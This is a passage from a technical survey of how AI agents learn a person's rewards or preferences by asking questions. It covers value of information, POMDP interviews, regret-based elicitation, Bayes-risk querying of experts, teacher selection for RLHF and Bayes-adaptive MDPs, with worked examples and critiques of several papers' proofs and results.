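| Is u at least 0.3? | 0.88 bits | 0.545 | 0.045 |

The question about 0.5 gives the most information because both answers are equally likely. However, people with a utility between 0.3 and 0.5 answer "no" and get the alternative, although they would prefer the other outcome. Asking about 0.3, where the two options are equally good, removes this error. An agent that minimises its uncertainty would therefore ask a different question from one that maximises the value of its decision.

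Chajewska and colleagues simulated interviews using the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women. They used four fifths of the data to build the prior and the rest for testing. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the system asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and lost 0.01 to 0.04 in utility on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015. Losses for individual women could be much larger and reached 0.28 under the looser threshold.

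The simulated answers always agreed with the recorded utilities, but real people find standard gambles difficult and often contradict themselves. They make most of their mistakes when the gamble's probability p is close to their point of indifference. Chajewska and colleagues' questions should be easier than usual, because p was on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference.

### Planning the whole interview

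This system chooses its questions myopically. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, instead treats the entire interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question, which has a cost and brings a possibly mistaken answer, or it can make a decision, which ends the interview. With c(q) as a negative number and b_o as the belief after answer o, the value of belief b is

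V(b) = max { max_d EU(d, b), max_q [ c(q) + γ Σ_o P(o | q, b) V(b_o) ] }

EU(d, b) is the expected utility of decision d. The second term includes the value of all later questions, because V appears on both sides of the equation. Cohn, Durfee and Singh's JQTP algorithm, which handles delayed answers, stops after one question but also plans the agent's work while it waits for the answer.

Boutilier constructed an example in which looking ahead is essential. Six outcomes form a ring. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. The system does not know which pair she likes. For each neighbouring pair, one decision gives each of its two outcomes with probability one half. Another decision always gives a seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

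Asking whether she likes a particular outcome narrows the six pairs to two at best. The best gamble is then worth 0.725, still less than 0.75. Every question therefore has an EVOI of zero, and a myopic system recommends the safe decision without asking anything. But two or three correct answers are enough to identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, and asking each question reduces utility by only 0.02.

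The equation for V is hard to solve because utilities are continuous, so there are infinitely many beliefs and questions. Boutilier represents a belief as a weighted mixture of blocks, each a uniform distribution over a range of values for every utility. An answer to "Is u at least p?", which may be wrong, splits a block at p and shifts weight towards the side it supports. The number of blocks can double with each question, so the system discards those with little weight.

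For each outcome, Boutilier trains a quadratic function to estimate the value of asking about it, given p and the edges of a single block. The training algorithm repeatedly samples a block and a question, computes the right-hand side of the equation from its current estimates, and adjusts the function to match the result. Training took about 3.3 hours for a problem with four outcomes. The system could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second.

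To extend these estimates to mixtures, Boutilier uses a proposition that the value of a question under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under the components. This is true of decisions, but not of questions. For example, suppose the two components in the three-action problem are "R1 is true" and "R2 is true", and the agent can ask a free question with a completely random answer before it must act. Under either component alone, the agent already knows what to do and earns 10, so by the proposition the question is worth 10 under any mixture of them. But an agent that considers the two equally likely learns nothing from the answer, and can earn only 1, by choosing C.

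The proof replaces the value of a mixed belief with the average of the values of its components. Since V is convex, this average is at least the true value and often exceeds it, which makes questions look better than they are. Boutilier reports that the system sometimes got stuck in loops or kept asking about one outcome when it already knew enough to decide. He attributes this to the roughness of the quadratic functions, but the false proposition may have contributed.

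The ring example does not depend on the approximation, so it still proves that myopic questioning can fail. It cannot show how often this happens in ordinary problems. Boutilier left a systematic comparison with myopic questioning to a longer version of the paper.

### Value against uncertainty in the Puddle World

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, applied the myopic approach to MDPs in 2010. Expected Myopic Gain (EMG) assumes that the agent can ask one question in its current state s and will never change its policy again after the answer. If V(π, b, s) is the expected value of policy π from s under belief b, the gain from answer o is

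Gain(o) = V(π_new, b_o, s) − V(π_old, b_o, s)

where π_old is the best policy for the belief before the answer and π_new is the best policy for b_o. Both terms use the new belief because an answer can be useful and still be bad news. Suppose the agent in the three-action problem gives R1 a probability of 0.7, so that A is its best action, worth 4. A source that is right 80% of the time then says "R2". The best action is now B, worth only 2.6, but A would be worth −2.6, so the agent gains 5.3 by switching. The answer "R1" would change nothing and has a gain of zero. EMG is the average gain over the possible answers, which is 2 here and always equals the EVOI.

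Cohn and colleagues also tested an agent that uses EMG to ask two questions. On a grid with nine states, two questions about the rewards of individual states raised the agent's value by 2.31 on average, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair of questions, chosen with hindsight. The agent did better because it could choose its second question after seeing the first answer. Computing the best adaptive pair was infeasible, so the experiment does not show how much the agent lost by being myopic.

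A cheaper alternative, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009, is called Active Sampling. The agent asks which action the person would take in the state where it is least certain of the answer. For each state s and action a, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into K intervals. It then computes μ_sa(k), the probability under its belief that the optimal policy chooses a in s with a probability in the k-th interval. The uncertainty about the state is

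H(s) = −(1 / |A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_sa(k) log μ_sa(k)

where |A| is the number of actions. Active Sampling doesn't have to compute a new policy for each possible answer. However, it ignores how likely the agent is to reach a state and how much it would lose there by choosing the wrong action.

In their 2011 comparison of the two methods, Cohn and colleagues used the Puddle World, a 21 × 21 grid with 441 states. The agent starts in a corner and can move one cell at a time in any of four directions. Each of two points on the grid spreads a positive or negative reward around it, so there can be a goal and a puddle, two goals or two puddles. Each point can be in one of 25 places, which gives 25 × 25 × 2 × 2 = 2,500 possible reward functions. The agent could ask a simulated operator, who always answered correctly, for the best action in up to five states. Cohn and colleagues measured how much worse the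 agent's policy was than the operator's.

| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 20 steps away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost 0 | EMG better throughout, Active Sampling about as good as random questions |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | EMG better for the first four questions |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | EMG better for the first question, Active Sampling better for the fourth and fifth |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | EMG better again |

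EMG was certain to perform best on the first question because, by definition, it selects the best single question. With a low discount factor, only rewards near the starting corner matter, so EMG concentrates its questions there, while Active Sampling wastes questions on distant cells.

At 0.99, rewards matter both along the way and at the destination, so EMG has no obvious region to concentrate on. Both methods choose questions one at a time, and the best individual questions do not necessarily make the best set. After four questions, Active Sampling's more even coverage led to a better policy.

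Cohn and colleagues expected this advantage to grow at 0.999, but it disappeared. When they examined the questions, they found that the agent's total reward now depended almost entirely on where it would settle. The penalty for walking through a puddle on the way is small compared with the reward it collects at the goal over a very long time. EMG therefore asked about the area around the goal, while Active Sampling did not favor that area.

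A second experiment, in a driving simulator, limited how long the agent had to choose a question. There were infinitely many states to ask about, so each method could evaluate only a random sample. Active Sampling was about 200 times faster than EMG at evaluating a question, and it found better questions when the agent had less than about three seconds. With more time, EMG did better. Cohn and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which Active Sampling ranked 16 questions and EMG evaluated them in that order until time ran out. The hybrid matched or beat both methods at every time limit.

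### Questions with k possible answers

These methods all choose from a given set of questions. In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) studied an agent that can ask any question with k possible answers. They proved that the agent only needs to consider questions that ask the person to choose among k decisions.

The proof turns any other question into one of this kind. The agent makes one decision after each of the k answers, so the question leads to at most k different decisions. The agent can instead ask which of these the person prefers. She picks the best of them under her true reward function, and the original question could never have led to a better one. In the three-action problem, the 80% source leads the agent to A or B and has an EVOI of 5, while asking the person whether she prefers A or B has an EVOI of 9.

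This argument assumes that the person compares the decisions without error. If she gave the right answer only 60% of the time, the EVOI of asking her about A and B would fall to 1, and the agent should ask the 80% source instead.

The result does not hold when the agent can ask several questions. Suppose there are four decisions, any ranking of them is possible, and the agent can ask two questions with two answers each. Two pairwise comparisons can eliminate at most two of the four decisions, so the agent may not find the best one. The agent can always find the best decision by first asking which pair contains it and then comparing the two decisions in that pair. Cohn and colleagues proved that questions about sets of decisions are sufficient for any number of questions, but note that people may find such questions hard to answer unless the sets are familiar categories.

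Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, describe a related result for systems that recommend products. If a person always picks her favourite option without error, the shortlist of k options that gives her the highest expected value from that pick is also the best question with k options. An online shop can therefore use the same list to sell products and learn about the customer. This list often differs from the k options with the highest individual expected values. In the three-action problem, the best pair is A and B, although C has a higher expected reward than either.

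Viappiani and Boutilier's fastest method, query iteration, improves a list by replacing each option with the one that would be best if the person chose it. If the list starts as A and C, A stays because choosing it implies R1, and B replaces C because choosing C implies R2. The list is now A and B, and another round changes nothing. In an experiment with 506 options, query iteration took 0.05 seconds, while an exact search for the best question took two weeks. However, query iteration can stop at a list that is not the best.

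They also built lists greedily, starting with the single best option and repeatedly adding the one that most raises the list's value. If no option has a negative value, a greedy list of k options achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the highest possible expected value. This is 75% for two options and never less than 63%.

Cohn and colleagues state the same guarantee for EVOI, but it holds only for the total value, not for the gain from asking. Suppose four reward functions are equally likely. A gives a reward of 1 under the first two, B gives 1 under the last two, and C gives 1.01 under the first and third. Without asking, the agent chooses C and expects a reward of about 0.5. Asking about A and B raises this to 1. The greedy method starts with C, adds A or B, and reaches about 0.75, which is three quarters of the best total but half of the possible gain.

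For an agent in an MDP, each decision is a whole policy, and there are usually far too many policies to check one by one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to build the greedy list without doing so. They start with the best policy for the mean reward and then repeatedly add the policy π that maximises

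Σ_R b(R) max { 0, V(π, R) − M(R) }

where V(π, R) is the value of π under R and M(R) is the highest value under R of any policy already on the list. They solve this as a mixed-integer linear programme, which represents the policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state. A yes-or-no variable for each candidate reward function records whether the new policy does better under it. This can become very slow when there are many candidates.

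People can't easily compare whole policies, so Zhang and colleagues then replace the policy question with one about short trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions from a common starting point. They choose the trajectories so that the person's answer leaves as little uncertainty as possible about how she would have answered the policy question.

They tested this on a simulated robot that collected rocks for an operator. When the robot could offer only two trajectories, their method beat two earlier ones. One of these chose the trajectories that would change the belief most, and the other chose those that differed most from each other. The lead was larger when one candidate reward function valued its rocks at 5 and the others at 1, because the robot mainly needed to know whether that candidate was true. The lead shrank as the number of trajectories offered grew. When the robot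 can ask many questions in a row, the other methods can do better, for example by ruling out about half of the candidates each time.

### Worst-case regret

The methods so far need a prior belief. Chajewska and colleagues could estimate one from earlier patients, but a new system may have no such data. Regret-based elicitation keeps only the set W of reward functions that are consistent with the person's answers. The maximum regret of a decision x is the most it could lose compared with the best decision:

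MR(x) = max_R∈W [ max_y R(y) − R(x) ]

The agent chooses the decision with the lowest maximum regret, called the minimax regret. In the three-action problem, A has a maximum regret of 20, because it could earn −10 when B would have earned 10. B has the same maximum regret, because the reverse could happen. C has a maximum regret of 9, so the agent chooses C.

An agent that minimizes its maximum regret chooses C even if R1 is almost certainly true, because the rule ignores probabilities. At a probability of 0.99 for R1, the expected reward is 9.8 for A and 1 for C. But the agent's regret from choosing C can't exceed 9, and this bound doesn't depend on a prior that may be wrong.

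The agent can also choose questions by their worst-case regret, which is the highest minimax regret that any answer could leave. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best shortlist is also the best question by this measure. In the three-action problem, asking whether the person prefers A or B reduces the worst-case regret from 9 to 0. Asking the 80% source doesn't reduce it, because neither answer rules out a reward function. Regret-based methods therefore work best when people answer reliably. Regan and Boutilier have applied them to the reward functions of MDPs.

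### Reducing only the uncertainty that matters

Another approach chooses questions by the information they provide but restricts the information to what affects the choice of policy. In 2021, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Sample several reward functions from the belief and find a good policy for each.
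2. Pick the two policies for which the difference in value is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that is expected to provide the most information about this difference.
4. Update the belief and repeat. At the end, plan for the mean reward.

In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot has four steps to collect food for a person and can ask her to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be optimal, and both include the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four. In larger simulations, including driving and robot control, they report that their method performed similarly to or better than earlier methods with significantly fewer questions.

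Measuring information also avoids one problem with myopic EVOI. In the three-action problem, a myopic agent never consults the source that is right 55% of the time, because a single answer has an EVOI of zero. That answer still contains a little information about whether A or B is better, so an agent that measures information would keep asking and eventually learn enough to switch. However, bits of information can't be compared directly with the cost of a question. EVOI has the same units as the reward, so an agent that uses it can tell when asking is no longer worthwhile.

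Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, keep a standard information measure but change the robot's belief. The robot first learns from a person's demonstrations, which usually attend to some aspects of the task and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. An earlier method sorts the task's features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories. The most informative questions are about the neglected features, because most of the robot's remaining uncertainty is about them.

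In simulations of two robot tasks, the corrected belief increased the reward by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. It also did better than keeping the original belief and asking specifically about the neglected features, so a precise criterion for choosing questions did not make up for a misleading belief.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people in a simulated coffee-carrying task. Each person used both the original and the corrected belief, with and without an explanation of which feature to focus on. In each of these four conditions, they completed two tasks of ten questions each. Both the corrected belief and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward function (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when the other was present (p = 0.002). Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but their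 rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly.

The researchers told participants what the robot should optimize, so the study tested whether the robot could recover an assigned reward function rather than people's own preferences. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which a robot would have to infer in practice. In the simulations, the robot sometimes put a well-taught feature on this list and so discarded useful information.

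Explanations can also hurt if the interview runs too long. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. The simulated person considered only that feature when answering, so the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested this with people.

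## Asking an expert when the state of the world is also hidden

The methods described so far assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and can see the result. A robot that takes spoken orders in an office may have neither advantage. It hears people through an unreliable speech recogniser, and it doesn't know how bad it would be to fetch the wrong thing or exactly how often the recogniser fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement* (Doshi, Pineau and Roy, 2008) studied an agent in this position that can ask an expert what to do next. *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012), by the same group, changed how the agent learns from the answers and tested it on more problems.

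### An unknown model and an expert

The agent's task is a POMDP. A model m of the task consists of the transition function, the reward function and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. All three are uncertain, so the agent holds a belief p(m) over models. It also needs a separate belief b_m about the current state for each model, because the same observation can be stronger or weaker evidence about the state depending on the model. In the tiger problem, a growl from the left is strong evidence that the tiger is on the left if the agent's hearing is 85% accurate, but weak evidence if it is 60% accurate.

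In principle, the agent could treat the model as part of the hidden state, as Boutilier did with the utility function, and solve the resulting larger POMDP. In a small dialogue task with an unknown reward function, standard solvers worked with four possible models but gave poor results with 48.

The agent can ask the expert, "I think this action is best. Should I do it?" If she says no, the agent suggests the next best action, and so on. The order of the suggestions shows her how uncertain the agent is, and she may tell it to gather more information before it commits. The method assumes that she knows the true model and everything the agent has done and observed, and that she answers immediately, unlike the operator in Cohn and colleagues' formulation.

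### Bayes risk

Let Q_m(b_m, a) be the value of taking action a now and then acting optimally in model m. The Bayes risk of a is the expected loss from taking it instead of the action that is best in the true model:

Risk(a) = Σ_m p(m) [ max_a′ Q_m(b_m, a′) − Q_m(b_m, a) ]

Both papers use the negative of this quantity. In the three-action problem, where A and B earn 10 or −10 depending on the true reward function and C always earns 1, the risk at even odds is 10 for A, 10 for B and 9 for C. If asking subtracts 5 from the reward, the agent should ask, because all three risks are higher than 5. If the agent instead assigns probability 0.8 to the reward function that favors A, the risk of A is only 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the agent should take A.

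For a single choice like this, the lowest risk equals the EVOI of a perfectly reliable source, which Chajewska and colleagues used to decide when to end an interview. In a longer task, these two quantities can differ, because Q_m assumes that the agent will know the true model from the next step on.

The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of models from the prior and find an approximately optimal policy for each.
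2. At each step, update every model's belief about the state and compute the Bayes risk of each action.
3. If the lowest risk is no more than the cost of a question, ξ, take that action. Otherwise, ask the expert and do as she says.
4. After an answer, increase the weight of the models that would have chosen the same action and reduce the weight of the others.
5. At intervals, draw new models that fit the agent's actions and observations, and weight them by how well they agree with all the expert's past answers.

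The last step is difficult because the agent never sees the states it has passed through. In the method of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the agent alternates between guessing a sequence of states that fits its observations and drawing new transition and observation probabilities that fit this sequence. After enough rounds, the draws follow the correct distribution given the history. The history contains no information about rewards, so the agent draws these partly from the prior and partly from a distribution centred on its current estimate.

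That estimate already reflects the expert's answers. The printed formula for the weights doesn't correct for this, so the answers influence the new sample twice. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call the weighted sample unbiased, but it would need that correction to be unbiased.

### Learning rewards from recommended actions

The agent never receives a numerical reward. It learns about rewards by comparing the expert's advice with what each candidate model, once solved, predicts the expert will recommend. In a shortened tiger problem, the agent can open the door it thinks is safe or leave. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the other earns −P, and leaving earns 0. The agent doesn't know P. The expert tells the agent to leave when the agent is 85% sure which door is safe, and to open that door when a second growl from the same side makes it 97% sure. A perfect expert would give both answers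 only if P is between about 57 and 321.

In the experiments, the agent treated each answer as having a 30% chance of disagreeing with the correct model, since the expert can make mistakes and the computed policies are approximate. An agreeing model's weight is therefore multiplied by 0.7 and a disagreeing model's by 0.3. (The 2012 formula has these factors the wrong way round, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.) If three values of P are equally likely at the start, the two answers change the belief like this:

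| P | Best action at 85% | Best action at 97% | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Open | Open | 0.23 |
| 100 | Leave | Open | 0.54 |
| 500 | Leave | Leave | 0.23 |

The agent has learned about the penalty without opening the wrong door. However, it can't learn the overall scale of the rewards from recommended actions, because multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best actions the same. The scale still matters because the Bayes risk is also multiplied by 10, and the agent compares that risk with a fixed cost of asking. The scale therefore has to come from the prior, which was a range for each reward in 2008 and a finite list of possible values in 2012.

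An agent can also ask for more than one action at a time. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the state is visible, the agent picks the starting state from which it expects to learn most about the reward function, and the expert demonstrates a whole trajectory from there. In a gridworld with mud, water and lava of unknown reward, the most informative starting state at one stage was the bottom right corner.

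### What the experiments found

Doshi and colleagues compared three agents on standard test problems. The first never updated its initial sample of models, the second learned from its own actions and observations, and the third did the same but also asked questions. The table shows how far each agent's reward fell, on average, below that of an optimal agent that knows the true model.

| Problem | Learning with questions | Learning without questions | No learning | Number of states |
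|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57 |
| Gridworld | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 | 26 |
| Shuttle | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8 |
| Tiger | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 | 2 |

The agent that asked questions did best on every problem, but its prior for the shuttle problem already favoured the correct transitions and observations. In the hallway problem, it was still asking at nearly every step after 50 repetitions, until the researchers told it which states could follow which.

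In 2012, Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested six problems with 2 to 26 states, using an uninformative prior. Each run had 5,000 steps, with 50 sampled models and a penalty of 1 per question. Asking raised the final reward by 60 in the tiger problem and by 125 in the gridworld, compared with gains of about 17 and 81 in the earlier experiments. In the shuttle problem, the agent that never asked had almost caught up by the end. The number of questions generally fell over time, but they plotted it without giving totals.

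These results show that access to an expert helps, but not that Bayes risk is a good way to choose when to ask, because no other agent asked the same number of questions at different times. An agent that follows expert advice will also score well on the steps where it asks, even if it learns nothing from the answers.

Rewards were the hardest part of the model to learn. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that the agent could learn transitions and observations in larger problems, but learning rewards from recommended actions alone started to become intractable beyond about 26 states.

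### What the agent can guarantee

Suppose the agent computes the Bayes risk exactly. At each step, it either takes an action with an expected loss of at most ξ or pays ξ for a question, so its total expected loss is at most ξ / (1 − γ). Doshi-Velez and colleagues also allow for a probability δ at each step that the agent misjudges the risk and gets stuck forever with the lowest reward, R_min. Its expected value V′ then satisfies

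V′ > η (V* − ξ / (1 − γ)) + (1 − η) R_min / (1 − γ)

where V* is the value of acting optimally in the true model and η = (1 − δ)(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)). With γ = 0.9, η is 0.91 if δ is 1% and 0.66 if δ is 5%.

The guarantee is an average over the agent's prior, so it offers no protection if the prior is wrong. It also requires more than 3,000 independent models. The agent in the experiments had 50, and the sampling method doesn't produce independent ones.

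The bound's worst case is a mistake the agent can't undo. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) addresses such mistakes in tasks where the agent can see the state. At each step, the agent can ask a mentor for the correct action before choosing its own.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also prove that the agent will ask only finitely many questions. It asks only when its models disagree, so each answer must contradict at least one of them. The proof assumes the agent permanently discards a contradicted model, but the actual algorithm only reduces that model's weight. The limit is also very high. For three unknown rewards between −10 and 10, with γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the formula in the 2008 paper gives a limit of 200³, or 8 million, questions.

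### What the one-step criterion misses

Because the agent assumes that it will know the true model after its next action, it can put off a question forever. Suppose it can choose one of A, B and C, which ends the task, or wait, which subtracts 0.5 from its reward and gives it no information. With γ = 0.9, it values waiting at −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5 under either reward function, which is 1.5 less than the 10 it could earn immediately. If asking subtracts 2, the agent will wait. It will repeat this choice at every step and end up with a total of −5, although asking at the start would have given it 10 − 2 = 8. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires a total above 10 − 2 / 0.1 = −10.

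The criterion also doesn't count how useful an answer is for later decisions. Suppose the agent faces the three-action problem twice and each question deducts 12 from its reward. It never asks, because the risk of C is only 9 each time, and it earns 2 in total. If it asked once, it would learn which gamble to take both times and earn 20 − 12 = 8.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and compare their criterion to QMDP, an older approximation that assumes all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. Unlike QMDP, their agent plans for uncertainty about the state, because it solves each sampled model as a POMDP. In the tiger problem, for example, it listens before opening a door. It never takes an ordinary action to learn about the model, but it can ask the expert, and the risk threshold limits its possible loss at any one step.

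They also give some evidence that the shortcut can work. In the dialogue task with four possible reward functions, the Bayes-risk agent performed about as well as the exact solution of the full problem. Both earned about the same median reward as an optimal agent that couldn't ask the expert, but their results varied much less. This was the only comparison with a planner that looked further ahead, and the task was very small.

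### Choosing whom to ask

Systems that learn from human feedback often have many people to ask, and some are more reliable or more expensive than others. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), the agent chooses the teacher whose next answer would most reduce the expected error in its belief. This choice is myopic and ignores cost. Later that year, *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) introduced the hidden utility bandit, in which the agent also has to earn rewards while it learns. The final version of that paper is *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026).

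A hidden utility bandit has a set of items, each with a fixed utility U, and a set of arms. At each step, the agent can pull an arm, which produces a random item. It sees the item and receives its utility, but doesn't see how much that is. Alternatively, it can pay a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items. The teacher prefers item i to item j with probability

P(i preferred to j) = exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j)))

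where β measures the teacher's reliability, as α does in Ramachandran and Amir's model of an expert. The agent knows each teacher's β and cost, but not the utilities or how often each arm produces each item.

This is a POMDP whose hidden state never changes. The agent solves it with POMCPOW, an online solver that plans only from the current belief. It repeatedly draws a possible hidden state from the belief, simulates a sequence of actions and observations, and adds the results to a search tree. To estimate the value beyond the end of the tree, it assumes the agent will keep pulling the arm that looks best under its belief at that point. Because the tree includes later actions, the agent can account for the benefit of one answer over many future pulls. The agent's choices approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, but Freedman and colleagues give no guarantee for a limited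 number.

Active teacher selection was tested on a system that recommends conferences to a student. The items are three types of paper, the arms are conferences, and the teachers are three professors with β = 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 tasks of 1,000 steps, with 25 runs of each, active teacher selection earned the highest discounted reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. A version that could decide when to ask but was assigned a professor at random usually failed to identify the best conference.

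The other main baselines asked questions on a fixed schedule and then stopped learning. They consulted only the professor with β = 0.01, whose answers are barely better than chance. Some of their disadvantage may therefore come from the choice of professor rather than the schedule.

### When a less reliable teacher is more useful

A less reliable teacher can sometimes give the agent more information. Suppose the agent knows that one item is better than another but not whether the gap in utility is 6 or 4.

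| β | Probability of a correct answer if the gap is 6 | If the gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.515 | 0.510 |
| 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.881 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The most reliable teacher always gives the same answer, so the agent learns nothing about the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 0.5 makes more mistakes when the gap is smaller, so the agent can learn about its size from how often the teacher is wrong. Freedman and colleagues make this argument for their professor with β = 0.01. But the agent would need about 40,000 of that professor's answers before the difference between 0.515 and 0.510 exceeded two standard errors, and the experiments lasted 1,000 steps.

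For this response model, the Fisher information in one answer about a gap Δ is β² p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. For a fixed gap, it is highest when βΔ is about 2.4, which means the teacher is right about 92% of the time. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses Fisher information to choose the comparison and the teacher together. Its algorithm maximises the determinant of the information matrix to make the confidence region for all the reward parameters as small as possible. This is useful for collecting a dataset within a fixed budget, but it doesn't account for which parameters matter to a decision or what the agent could earn instead of asking.

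The agent may also have to estimate each teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate these values, up to a common scale, from how often each teacher makes mistakes on one pair of items. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is very large for the less reliable teacher, whose true value was 0.01, although they call the estimates accurate.

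The printed limits on the number of questions are also wrong. The upper limit for obtaining r correct answers with confidence κ is r(1 − p) / (pκ), which falls as the required confidence rises. For ten correct answers from a teacher who is right 60% of the time, it gives about 7 questions at 99% confidence, fewer than the ten answers needed. The lower limit is negative whenever κ is greater than p. The algorithm uses neither formula, so the errors don't affect the experimental results.

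### Costs, trust and disagreement

In a second experiment, the arms were two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, the items were symptoms, and the "teachers" were tests. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62, all scaled down by the same factor. Active teacher selection identified the better vaccine with few tests, but it earned slightly less reward than an agent that chose arms at random and never tested anyone. Freedman and colleagues count finding the best vaccine as a second goal of the trial, but the agent's objective includes only the reward during the trial. The objective should also assign a value to knowing the best vaccine if that knowledge will be useful afterwards.

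An agent can also learn from an expert without asking anything. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia and Dyer, 2025) studies a bandit problem in which the learner sees the outcomes of an expert working at the same time. At each step, the learner updates its belief from either its own outcome or the expert's, whichever it expects to be more informative about the best action. The paper also proposes ways for the learner to infer when to stop trusting the expert, who may be ineffective or compromised.

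Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers share one utility function and differ only in reliability and cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats it as an open question whether a system should aim for average preferences, those of particular groups or a compromise. If teachers want different things, an agent that assumes shared preferences may mistake teachers with minority views for unreliable ones and ask them less often. Freedman and colleagues warn of a similar bias and suggest auditing the reliability estimates and setting fairness constraints on who gets asked.

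## Learning rewards by collecting them

An agent that sees the reward each of its actions earns can learn about the reward function without asking anyone. An online shop, for example, finds out at checkout how much profit its suggestions brought in. The most informative action is often not the one that earns the most, so the agent has to balance learning against earning.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

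The Bayes-adaptive MDP turns this balance into an ordinary planning problem. Its state, known as a hyper-state, is a pair (s, b) of the physical state s and the agent's belief b about the unknown model. Suppose the agent knows the transition function and is uncertain only about the reward function R. If it takes action a in state s and sees reward r, it updates b to b′ by Bayes' rule, with r as the evidence. Let P(r | s, a, b) be the probability that it gave to r beforehand. The optimal value of a hyper-state then satisfies the Bellman equation

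V(s, b) = max_a [ m_b(s, a) + γ Σ_r P(r | s, a, b) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′) ]

The first term is the mean reward, which the agent expects to earn now. The second term is the value of continuing from the next state with the new belief, so it includes the benefit of what the agent learns from r. In Cohn and colleagues' formulation, the belief could evolve as a separate process because the robot never saw its rewards. Here every action can change the belief, so the two processes merge.

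A policy that solves this equation is Bayes-optimal. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) point out in *VariBAD* that such a policy explores only when doing so raises the expected total reward over the remaining time. On average, it can't do better than an agent that knows R from the start.

This problem is also a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, R). An action moves s according to T and leaves R unchanged, and the agent then observes the new physical state and the reward. Because the agent sees s directly, it is uncertain only about R, and b is enough to describe its belief. Rewriting this POMDP as an MDP over beliefs gives the Bellman equation above. An agent in a POMDP doesn't automatically observe its reward, so the Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the reward to the observations.

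Most research on Bayes-adaptive MDPs deals with unknown transitions rather than unknown rewards. The agent keeps a count φ(s, a, s′) of how often action a has led from s to s′, including imaginary counts from its prior, and predicts s′ with probability φ(s, a, s′) / Σ_s″ φ(s, a, s″). According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, researchers usually take the reward function as given because designers can set it from their knowledge of the task, while transitions are often hard to specify in advance. When an agent doesn't know what a person wants, rewards are harder to specify than transitions. The model also covers this case if the hyper-state includes a belief about rewards.

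### A bandit with two steps

A bandit is a problem with a single physical state and several actions, called arms. Suppose the agent has two arms, one known and one unknown, and can make two pulls with no discounting. The known arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The unknown arm pays 1 with probability θ, and the agent considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After x successes and y failures on the unknown arm, the probability that its next pull succeeds is (x + 1) / (x + y + 2), by Bayes' rule. This is 1/2 before the first pull, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

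If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it should repeat it after a success and switch to the known arm after a failure. Its expected total is

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 13/12

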